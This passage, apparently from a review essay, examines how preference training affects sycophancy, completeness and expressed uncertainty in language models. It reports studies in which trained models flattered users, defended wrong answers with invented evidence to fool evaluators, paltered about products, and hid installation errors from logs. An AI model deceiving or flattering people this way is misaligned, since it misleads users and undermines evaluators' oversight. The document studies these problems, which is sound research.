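| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The measure of willingness to repair the relationship combined apologising, doing something to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. Cheng and colleagues also analysed messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of the participants who had been criticised, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been affirmed. People trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI, but this did not protect them from its influence.

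People gave higher ratings to replies that made them less willing to apologise. Training on such ratings would reward affirmation. But the experiments had no neutral condition, and the critical model's instructions described the participant's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference in ratings may come from dislike of harsh criticism. The researchers had considered neutral replies, but found that readers often took them as affirming.

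The experiment on people's own conflicts also doesn't test whether they prefer a false answer, because the researchers deliberately looked for situations in which reasonable people could support either side, and nobody established who was right. The imagined conflicts provide better evidence because they come with a community verdict, though a Reddit verdict is a weak standard of truth. In every experiment, each participant rated only one adviser. Participants might have judged affirming and critical replies differently if they had seen them side by side, as raters often do.

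According to the author-coupling conjecture, people reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt. In these results, the estimated gain in quality was no larger for people's own conflicts than for imagined ones. This is only weak evidence against the conjecture, because a live conversation differs from a single written reply in many other ways.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that training for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more appeasing. Their experiments show that users want affirmation, which could produce this effect. However, they did not compare any model before and after preference training, so their results do not show what caused the affirmation they measured. OpenAI's account of its withdrawn GPT-4o update is more direct evidence that such training can make a model more appeasing, but it covers only one product and includes no controlled test.

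### Approval without greater accuracy

Testing whether training changes a model's accuracy requires comparing the same model before and after training. Wen and colleagues did this on two kinds of task with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers first fine-tuned a model for each task, then trained it further with PPO.

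The researchers used two reward models for the questions. One learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena votes, and the other learned from human judgements of arguments on this task. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with human judgements at 0.59, nearly as closely as one person's judgements correlated with another's (0.63).

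The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the results. The evaluators had three minutes for each question about a passage and ten minutes for each program. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Correct judgements earned higher pay, so the evaluators had a financial reason to look for mistakes, unlike raters on a flat rate.

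| Task and reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate before and after training | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgements | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

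The last column includes only problems that both versions of the model got wrong. Correctness barely increased in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators' error rate rose above 50%, which is worse than random guessing.

The trained models had become more persuasive. They defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with consistent but untrue arguments. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually check for.

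Even at face value, this experiment shows only that approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same. It doesn't show that preference training lowers accuracy. It also doesn't test sycophancy, because the evaluators had not told the model what they believed.

### The dispute over the reward set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that both reward models for the question task judged answers without seeing the passage, so the models could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the passage.

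The model in training had a similar problem, because the code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, about 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. On questions with two options, the model's accuracy was about 52% before PPO and about 50% afterwards. It was guessing throughout, so training could not have reduced its accuracy much.

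Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both models the full passage. This required switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. They also changed the prompts to have the model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it.

Wen's team answered that they had limited the information deliberately. They said their reward model lacked the passage because real evaluators can't check a long text in a few minutes, and that human judges in earlier research had not seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations, and that the original paper does not mention the restrictions. Wen's team also defended shortening the passages as common practice when computing power is limited. They said the misleading behaviour was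 unintended because they had neither told the model to deceive people nor directly rewarded it for doing so.

The reply is reasonable for the reward model, because many raters judge claims they have no time to check, and a reward model without the passage crudely imitates them. The reply is much less convincing for the model in training, which can't learn to answer correctly from a passage it never receives. That left persuasion as the main way to earn a higher reward, a situation developers would normally try to avoid.

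The criticism also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues attribute the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, entirely to the missing text. But when they removed the text again in a control run, keeping the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance and the original pattern did not return. The newer model or the new prompts must therefore also have made a difference. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations.

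The programming result has held up better against the criticism. The reward checked two easy tests, and the model's programs became better at passing a hurried inspection without becoming much more correct. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but nobody has shown that removing these limits would eliminate the effect.

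### Gains in accuracy

The corrected experiment is evidence that preference training can make a model more accurate. Accuracy rose by 23 points even though the reward model had learned from general human preferences, with no answer key. Once the reward model was given the passage, a correct answer with real supporting evidence could apparently score higher than a persuasive wrong one.

OpenAI's early results support the same conclusion. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. It also made up information about half as often on tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text. These comparisons cover the whole training process, so the contractors' demonstrations may explain some of the improvement. The results still contradict any general claim that training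 on human preferences makes models less truthful.

These gains are compatible with raters' weakness for agreement, since most questions contain no mistaken belief for the model to endorse.

### Agreement before preference training

Some of the tendency of finished models to agree with users was present before preference training, though researchers have disagreed about how much. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced this tendency. A later rerun of one of their tests, using OpenAI's base models, found little or no sycophancy.

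*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) argues that part of the disagreement comes from counting how often a model changes its answer. That count depends on both how much a user's claim influences the model and how sure the model was to begin with.

They measure certainty by the model's lead, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of its own answer and that of the answer the user suggests. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and a particular wrong answer 10%. Its lead is the logarithm of 8, or 2.08. After the user suggests the wrong answer, the probabilities become 50% and 40%, and the lead falls by 1.86 to 0.22, but the model still gives the right answer. A less certain model that started at 60% and 20% would have a lead of only 1.10, so the same reduction would change its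 answer.

Post-training, which is all the training after pretraining, tends to make models more certain. A finished model can therefore change its answer less often than its base model even when it gives the user's claim just as much weight.

Yao and colleagues applied this method to 13 versions of open models from five families, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each family included a base model and at least one later stage. They tested the models on four sets of multiple-choice questions, varying who made the false claim, how reliable that person was and how firmly they stated it.

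Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor of the subject than to someone who usually gets such questions wrong. Later training changed how strongly the models deferred but not the ranking of the sources. Some deference is sensible, since a professor's opinion is evidence about the answer. It counts as a fault in the test because the researchers chose a claim they knew to be false.

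Giving in to objections had a different origin. After the model answered, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers. Every later version abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did, even when the two were equally certain. When the objection named an alternative, most of the later versions gave up answers they were certain of nearly as readily as answers they were unsure of. A model that treated the objection as evidence should have been less likely to change its answer when it was more certain.

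Two of the families include versions saved after supervised fine-tuning but before preference training, and these also gave way more often than their base models. Learning from demonstrations was therefore enough to produce some of the behaviour. But the demonstrations could have passed it on from older models that had gone through preference training, just as OpenAI's reused data passed on mentions of goblins.

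Other recent studies suggest different origins for models' tendency to abandon their answers when challenged. Yao and colleagues report that one team found base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned about half their answers after a simple challenge, while another found that the tendency increased mainly during preference training. The methods differ because base models have no standard way to take part in a conversation, so researchers have to improvise one.

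### How far the measurements reach

A single sycophancy rate can hide differences between kinds of sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five main ways of measuring sycophancy and observes that researchers do not test whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compares three proposed kinds across 948 situations. Their outputs looked much alike, but they had distinct internal representations and relied on different parts of the model, so a change that reduces one kind may leave another in place.

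In earlier studies that Yao and colleagues review, chat models dropped a correct answer on 10% to 80% of questions when challenged, depending on the model and the wording of the challenge. A company could report a large improvement just by changing the challenge from "You're wrong" to "Are you sure?"

The available rates also come from older systems. Cheng and colleagues ran their tests between March and August 2025, on models that included GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The open models in the October 2026 study are small and mostly date from 2024. Companies have since changed their models and training, so the 87% endorsement rate is a poor estimate for the leading models of late 2026, whose rates could be higher or lower.

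## What happens to completeness and expressed uncertainty

Tests for sycophancy check whether an answer endorses the user's view. But an answer can also mislead by omitting something or by sounding more certain than it should, even when the user has expressed no view.

### Complete answers and long answers

An answer is complete if it includes everything the user needs. Suppose a user has saved £40,000 for a house deposit, needs the money in 18 months and asks whether to put it in a property fund until then. The assistant replies that the fund has returned 9% a year over the past decade, that losing one tenant makes little difference because the fund owns 60 buildings, and that its fees are below average.

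Every sentence is true, but the reply omits that the fund's managers can suspend withdrawals and that the last suspension lasted two years. For this user, that decides the question. The one-sentence reply "Probably not, because the fund can suspend withdrawals and you need the money in 18 months" would be much shorter and more complete.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which an assistant mentions a fund's strong past returns but not its high risks. The paper calls this paltering, which means using true statements selectively so that they mislead.

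Completeness depends on the user's purpose, so a word count can't measure it. Someone investing for 30 years might care more about the fees than about a suspension. To measure completeness, an expert would have to list the facts a particular user needs and then check how many each answer contains.

### Why omissions escape ratings

Raters can check the text for false statements, but to notice an omission they must already know what should be there. Crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues often missed errors in the text itself, especially in assertive answers, and a missing warning is even harder to notice.

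Suppose raters compare the two replies about the property fund. Those who know how serious a suspension would be choose the short warning 90% of the time. The rest find the longer reply more informative and choose it 60% of the time. The longer reply wins most comparisons if fewer than one in five raters understand the risk. If one in ten does, it wins 55% of the time, so its reward is 0.20 higher than the short warning's.

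Comparing answers side by side can help, because a rater who reads the warning in one answer may notice that the other lacks it. But as with agreement, the reward model can learn that the warning matters only from pairs in which one answer includes it and the other doesn't. If the base policy mentions suspensions in 10% of its answers, 81% of random pairs won't mention them in either answer. A user who gives a thumbs-up usually sees only one answer, and rates it long before trying to withdraw the money.

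### Attributes missing from the reward

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to study the more general question of what strong optimisation does to something the reward leaves out. In the model, a person values several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another.

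Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its lowest possible value in that state. If one were any higher, the machine could lower it, use the freed resources to raise one that is in the objective, and score better.

This need not be harmful, because the lowest value may be tolerable. Their second theorem gives two conditions that together make harm certain. The first is that any change to the world, taken far enough, becomes impossible or undesirable, which tends to hold when each attribute brings diminishing returns. The second is that an attribute missing from the objective can fall low enough to cause harm. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually leaves the person worse off than at the start, however well the machine optimises.

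One of their examples is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four scores, and the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16. If the objective counts only revenue and engagement, raising them equally improves the total at first, until it peaks at 20 when all four scores are 5. Raising them further lowers the total. If no score can go below zero, the system ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being at zero, for a total of 14.1.

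A fixed-length answer works similarly. If raters reward information about returns, a clear layout and a friendly tone, but don't notice whether the answer mentions suspensions, then any words about suspensions take up space that could be used to raise the score. The highest-scoring 100-word answer would therefore leave out the warning about suspensions.

Preference training usually has a weaker effect than in this model, because it only reweights the base policy's answers by their reward. If a warning doesn't affect the reward and takes no space from anything else, training leaves its frequency unchanged. An unrewarded warning becomes rarer only if it competes with something that raters reward, for example because the answer has a length limit or because the warning makes the rest of the answer less appealing, as bad news often does.

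### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater may also be unable to see the facts that would reveal an omission. ChatGPT users, for instance, can rate an answer that draws on web pages they haven't read. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the effects of training on such ratings. In the paper's model, the rater sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest and rates the result by its expected value under that belief. Training then favours whatever looks best to the rater.

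They define two ways in which this can go wrong, both relative to the policy that would really be best:

- Deceptive inflation occurs when a policy makes the rater overestimate its results by more, and thereby looks better to the rater.
- Overjustification occurs when a policy makes the rater underestimate its results by less, but the real results get worse. The policy is paying too much to prove that it did well.

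Both can appear in the property-fund example. Suppose some funds can suspend withdrawals and others can't, and the rater doesn't know which kind a given fund is. An answer that doesn't mention suspensions is worth 10 to the user if the fund can't suspend withdrawals, and 0 if it can. An answer that discloses that the fund can suspend withdrawals is worth 6. If the fund can't, the assistant can attach pages of documents to prove it, but these take time to read and reduce the answer's value to 8.

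When an answer doesn't mention suspensions, the rater thinks there is some chance that the fund has the rule. The table shows which answer would score higher.

| Rater's suspicion | Apparent value of saying nothing | Fund can suspend withdrawals | Fund cannot suspend withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Saying nothing | Saying nothing |
| 30% | 7 | Saying nothing | Attaching documents |
| 60% | 4 | Disclosing the rule | Attaching documents |

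Disclosure would serve the user best in the first case, and a short answer would in the second. No single level of rater suspicion produces both. A trusting rater rewards omission (deceptive inflation), while a suspicious one rewards unnecessary documents (overjustification). At 30% suspicion, the rater rewards both omission and unnecessary documents.

Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this result, assuming that what happens fully determines what the rater sees. A policy that is best by the ratings but not in reality must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is best in reality but not by the ratings. The result also covers DPO, because that method learns from the same rater comparisons.

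Their two examples involve an assistant that installs software while a person reads the log. In the first, the assistant can hide error messages, and training favours hiding a failed installation unless the person suspects this strongly enough. In the second, a successful installation leaves no message unless the assistant switches on detailed logging, which the person finds tiresome. If the person distrusts an empty log, training favours the detailed one anyway. In small simulations, the assistant's behaviour changed at the level of suspicion that the theory predicted, except in four settings of the second example.

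These simulations used artificial raters with known beliefs, so they confirm the mathematics but do not show how often either problem occurs in commercial training. The problem would disappear if raters knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, an assumption Lang and colleagues consider unrealistic.

### Selective truths after preference training

Liang and colleagues tested something close to the property-fund case with real language models. In their simulated shop, an assistant helps a user choose between three products. The user can see only the prices and asks about a feature, such as 8K resolution on a television. The assistant has a table of product details, which shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that it doesn't, or leaves this unclear.

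The researchers compared two small Llama models with versions trained through RLHF for immediate user satisfaction. For Llama 3 8B, the table gives the percentage of cases in which the assistant claimed the product had the feature.

| What the assistant's information showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

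Training changed the model's claims to the user much more than its beliefs, which the researchers estimated from its answers to multiple-choice questions. A loss of knowledge therefore doesn't fully explain the change in its claims. Satisfaction still rose, and more than 80% of the trained model's answers got the top rating.

An AI judge also looked for four kinds of misleading language, and all four increased after RLHF. Paltering, or using selected true statements to mislead, rose most (57.8%), followed by claims without evidence (55.6%), fluent but empty rhetoric (39.8%) and vague qualifiers such as "many experts say" (26.8%). These figures appear to be percentage points. RLHF therefore made the answers both more padded and more selective.

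Liang and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much empty rhetoric and paltering each reduced the value of users' final choices. Empty rhetoric had no meaningful effect before or after training. Paltering reduced the value by 0.49 before training and by 0.89 afterwards, when it was the most damaging of the four kinds of language in the regression. However, the regression accounts only for those four kinds. An assistant has more reason to be selective in describing a bad product, so some of the harm attributed to paltering may come from the product itself.

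The shop is an extreme case, because the user can't check anything and gives a rating before using the product. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of assistant, all four faults rose by only about 8 to 10 points. The labels are also uncertain, because human annotators barely agreed on which answers were misleading. The AI judge matched their majority verdict 70–90% of the time, depending on the fault.

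Instructions can also make a model's answers selective. When the researchers instructed several commercial models to serve a company's interests as well as the user's, all four faults became more common. An assistant with such instructions may leave out an unwelcome fact even if its training never rewarded doing so.

### How reward models treat length and vagueness

If reward models could recognise useful content, they would distinguish a longer answer that adds a missing fact from one that repeats itself. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how reward models respond to five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

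For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote 100 answers to increase it, then rewrote the results to reduce it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions, so that traces of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which version was better. The researchers then scored the pairs with four open reward models.

The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it only 33.7% of the time. The reward models preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, which is close to indifference, whereas people clearly disliked jargon and preferred that version in only 20.9%. The reward models strongly preferred lists, but so did people.

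Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The disagreement may come from the training data, where the researchers found that when only one of two answers contained a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. These preferences are modest, and the answers with lists or jargon may also have had better content.

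The vagueness test bears most directly on completeness. GPT-4o wrote the vague version from instructions to give an overview that "sounds comprehensive" and touches on many aspects without explaining them. The specific version covered one aspect in depth at about the same length. The reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs.

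Someone who rewards breadth in this way may be rewarding the appearance of completeness. In the property-fund case, a vague answer might tell investors to consider "liquidity", a word that covers suspensions but won't help a user who doesn't know what it means. Still, the vague versions mentioned more topics, and a specific answer about fees could leave out suspensions. The questions came mostly from research on language processing, and the researchers judged these pairs themselves, so the result may not apply to financial or medical advice.

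The length test doesn't completely separate padding from content either. GPT-4o was supposed to change only the length, but in the paper's example about exercise, the longer answer specifies aerobic activity for at least 30 minutes a day, which the shorter one does not.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models with new data. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and kept the original label. This taught the reward models to prefer an answer without the feature to a worse answer with it. They used 500 to 1,000 artificial pairs per feature.

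Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. Most of the improvement was in vagueness and jargon. For length, disagreement fell by only 3.4 points, well within the margin of error. Disagreement rose slightly for lists and sycophancy, which the reward models had not favoured more than people did. The researchers did not train a policy with the corrected reward models, so the effect on a trained model's answers is unknown. The method also has a weakness in handling completeness. The longer answer loses in every artificial pair for length, so none of these pairs includes extra words that the user needs.

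Other developers have already pushed some reward models too far in this direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They compared an incorrect answer with two versions of the correct answer, a concise one of about 170 words on average and a verbose one of about 480. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer higher.

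| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones of about the same length, but it usually picked the correct answer when that answer was longer. The four newer models, by contrast, became less accurate when the correct answer was verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this drop to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for length. Mistakes in the verbose versions, which an 8-billion-parameter model wrote, could also explain some of it.

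The two studies seem to conflict on whether reward models favour longer answers, but they tested different things. Bharadwaj and colleagues used general questions and reward models trained on an earlier version of the Skywork data, while Fein and colleagues used mathematics problems, where extra explanation is easy to recognise as unnecessary. Whether preference training makes answers longer depends on the reward model and the task, and neither study supports the assumption that it always does.

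### The cost of admitting doubt

An answer can contain all the relevant facts and still leave out how reliable they are. Fein and colleagues measured how reward models score answers that express uncertainty. They took correct and incorrect answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and began some with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

A reward model with accurate knowledge of the subject should rank a plain correct answer highest, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a confident wrong one last. The reward models departed from this order in two ways. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't, they picked the correct answer 22.6 percentage points less often on average, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for the older DeBERTa model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. They also usually scored a confident wrong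 answer higher than the same answer with a hedge.

A reward model can reasonably prefer a plain correct answer, because hedging a known fact makes an answer less useful. But the newer reward models penalised hedges almost regardless of whether they got the question right. On the mathematics questions they got wrong, all four still preferred the plain version of the correct answer at least 99% of the time. Training on these rewards would give a policy little incentive to hedge more on questions it is likely to get wrong.

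The size of the penalty may depend on the wording. The phrase in the test is vague and gives no reason for the doubt. Raters might respond better to "the two sources I found give different dates", which gives the user useful information. The penalty also had exceptions, such as one set of general-knowledge questions on which the AllenAI model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher 63% of the time.

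A related test used answers that ended with a statement of low, medium or high confidence. Ideally, a reward model would prefer high confidence on questions it can answer and low confidence on the others. Across the five reward models, the correlation between preferred confidence level and accuracy ranged from almost zero to 0.35.

The user's confidence, by contrast, could sway the scores. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model otherwise got right, the model favoured that answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

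### Tests that reward guessing

Models would have an incentive to hide uncertainty even if every rater valued an honest "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) traces this incentive to how researchers score tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for abstaining. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever the model has any chance of being right, even if it is picking one of 365 possible birthdays.

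Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that abstains when unsure scores 60, while the one that guesses can expect to score 68 and give 32 wrong answers. The guessing model would rank higher on a leaderboard, even though users might find the other one more trustworthy.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose the test's designers want a model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake, so that the expected score from answering is

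$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75%, and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) With the 3-point penalty, the guessing model in the example would have an expected score of −28, while the one that abstains would still score 60.

The proposal is to state the threshold in the instructions for each question. A single model could then do well at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers. If the threshold is hidden, a model tuned for one threshold will do badly at another.

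Scoring that gives no credit for abstaining encourages models to guess, even if the judge is perfectly accurate and nobody prefers a confident tone. This incentive can affect a model through reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, or through a company's choice to release whichever version scores best. In September 2025, nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric could still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing invented facts.

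"Why Language Models Hallucinate" explains why guessing should survive training, but it does not measure how much of the guessing in current models comes from test scores. Some of it begins in pretraining. By the paper's analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Preference training can make a model more accurate about common misconceptions, as InstructGPT's results suggest, while test scoring still favors guessing obscure dates.

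Right-or-wrong scoring rewards guesses on short questions, but it could encourage omissions in longer answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest that their framework could count a biography as an error if it contains any falsehood. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, a biography with two claims passes about 90% of the time and one with ten claims about 60%. A model trained on this score would do best by writing very little.

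### Which way each pressure pushes completeness

These incentives don't all push in the same direction, and some can make an answer look more complete while leaving out what matters.

| Pressure | Likely effect on completeness |
|---|---|
| Reward for length | Adds useful content, padding or both |
| Penalty for length | Removes padding, and also useful content that earns little reward |
| Raters who can't see omissions | Removes unwelcome facts |
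| Raters who distrust short answers | Adds evidence, sometimes more than the user needs |
| Reward for breadth | Mentions more topics but explains each one less |
| Penalty for hedging | Removes information about how reliable the answer is |
| No credit for abstaining | Fills gaps with guesses |
| Penalty for any false claim | Removes claims that might be wrong, including useful ones |

Raters' preference for length is the hardest to classify, because users sometimes need the extra words. Suppose the assistant can add a warning about suspensions to its answer on the property fund. Few raters recognise the warning's importance, so its content adds only 0.05 to the reward. If raters' preference for length adds another 0.10 for each extra passage, the warning raises the reward by 0.15 in total. With β at 10, a policy that originally included the warning in 20% of answers would include it in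 53%.

Suppose the developer replaces the length bonus with a penalty of the same size. The warning's total reward becomes −0.05, and its frequency falls to 13%. A passage about past returns that raters value at 0.40 still earns 0.30, so it remains common. The answers are shorter and contain less padding, but users are less likely to learn about suspensions.

Rewarding length would not protect a warning that raters disliked. If the warning lowered the reward by 0.20 because it was discouraging, a length bonus of 0.10 would still leave a net loss of 0.10, and the policy could earn the same bonus by writing more about the fund's buildings. To keep the warning without encouraging padding, the developer has to reward the warning itself, which requires raters or a checklist that can detect when it is missing.

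## Explaining the tendencies by incentives or by intent

In the property-fund example, the raters were looking for useful answers, and the developer who penalised length was trying to cut padding. The ratings and the penalty together made the warning about suspensions rarer, although nobody wanted users to miss it. An incentive explanation attributes a tendency like this to what earned a reward and does not require that anyone aimed at the result, whereas an intent explanation requires that someone or something did.

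### Whose intent

The complaint that a chatbot flatters people "on purpose" could be about the company, the raters or the model. The company could want flattery because flattered users come back. Raters could set out to reward flattery. The model could have something like a goal of winning approval. None of these claims implies the others. For example, a company could deliberately reward flattery and get a model that flatters out of simple habit, without any goal of winning approval. A model could also come to pursue approval even if the company that trained it wanted only accuracy.

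The raters' intent usually explains the least about a model's tendencies. Raters have reasons for their choices, but those reasons concern the particular answers in front of them. If 1,000 people make 60 choices each and theTOTAL favours answers that agree with the user, no single rater has seen that pattern. The exception would be a group of raters who coordinate to push the model in some direction.

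It is less obvious what intent would mean for a model. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance offers a workable answer, which is to predict what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. People do this when they say that a chess program wants to protect its queen. The description is useful because it helps people predict the program's moves, whatever is going on inside it.

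By this standard, saying that a model wants approval is justified if that description predicts its behaviour better than a list of habits does. Suppose a model learns that the person judging its answers dislikes agreement. A model that wants approval would then start to disagree, whereas one with only a habit of agreeing would go on agreeing.

### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

The best-known account of incentives that defeat their own purpose comes from management research. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, describes organisations that reward the behaviour they are trying to discourage and fail to reward the behaviour they want.

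One of Kerr's cases is an insurance company that judged the accuracy of its payments for surgery by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers protested when the company paid too little, but they often kept quiet when it paid too much. New staff soon learned the informal rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!" A thumbs-down button can miss errors in the same way, because users who may object to an unwelcome correction can't object to a flattering mistake they haven't noticed. Kerr's list of common follies also includes hoping for candour while rewarding "agreeing with the boss".

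Most of the causes Kerr gives involve no bad faith. Managers like simple numerical measures, they reward the parts of a job that are easy to see, and they sometimes put fairness ahead of efficiency. But he also lists hypocrisy, where the organisation is getting the behaviour it wants and only claims to want something else. A mismatch between a company's stated hopes and its rewards therefore does not prove that the result was an accident.

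These tendencies may also reflect a compromise. In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) reply to Kerr that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and may have good reason to reward one while hoping for the other. A chatbot company wants people to enjoy its product and to hear the truth. It might reward enjoyment directly and rely on other parts of training for accuracy, knowing that the two will sometimes conflict.

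### Patterns that nobody designed

In *Invisible-Hand Explanations*, Nozick (1994) describes an invisible-hand explanation as one in which a pattern that looks designed arises from the actions of people who had no such pattern in mind. A hidden-hand explanation instead attributes apparently accidental or unrelated events to someone's design.

Nozick describes two mechanisms that can produce a pattern without a designer. One is a filter, which removes everything that doesn't fit the pattern. An A/B test that discards the less popular versions of a model works like a filter. The other is a series of local adjustments, each of which changes the conditions for the others. Something similar happens when separate teams each tune their own reward signal to the current model.

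Edna Ullmann-Margalit analyzed the invisible hand more fully in 1978. She distinguished between explaining how a pattern emerges, by adding up many people's actions, and explaining why it lasts, by its usefulness to the society that has it. *The Invisible Hand And The Cunning Of Reason* (Ullmann-Margalit, 1997) argues that conservatives who use the invisible hand against social planners overlook this distinction. Sycophancy in chatbots may have emerged from thousands of separate ratings and then lasted because it keeps users, and a company is better placed to notice this second cause.

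Her 1978 account required that the people involved neither foresee nor intend the pattern. Curren (1987), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered*, finds this too strict. Traders might foresee that the price of beets will rise, or even try to push it up, without any power over it. He proposes instead that an invisible-hand explanation fails only if one person or group has the power to produce the pattern, foresees it and tries to bring it about.

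Unlike a beet trader, a company that trains a chatbot sets the rewards and decides what to release. Because it has that power, the question is what it foresaw and intended.

### How selection differs from an incentive

Kerr's employees respond to incentives because they know about them. He writes that most organisms look for information about what earns rewards and then do those things, or pretend to. Preference training makes high-scoring answers more likely even if the model never represents the reward, so "selection" describes it more exactly than "incentive". OpenAI's models could acquire their habit of mentioning goblins without any information about which reward favoured it.

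Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, develops this point for reinforcement learning methods such as PPO. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without the task to doing the task without the reward. He imagines a person who presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever was guiding the robot at that moment, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot wasn't acting to get the button pressed, so training has no such motive to strengthen.

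Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that seek it, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns a reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for passing on genes without producing creatures that care chiefly about doing so. Similarly, a set of comparisons could equally favour a model that agrees with users, one that repeats what users seem to believe and one that tries to score well with raters.

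The main reply to Turner is that a training method that only reinforces behaviour can still produce a system that pursues reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of his essay, describes a machine with two levers, of which only the left one pays. A simple network with no input learns to pull the left lever. If training stops and the payoffs swap, the network keeps pulling left and earns nothing.

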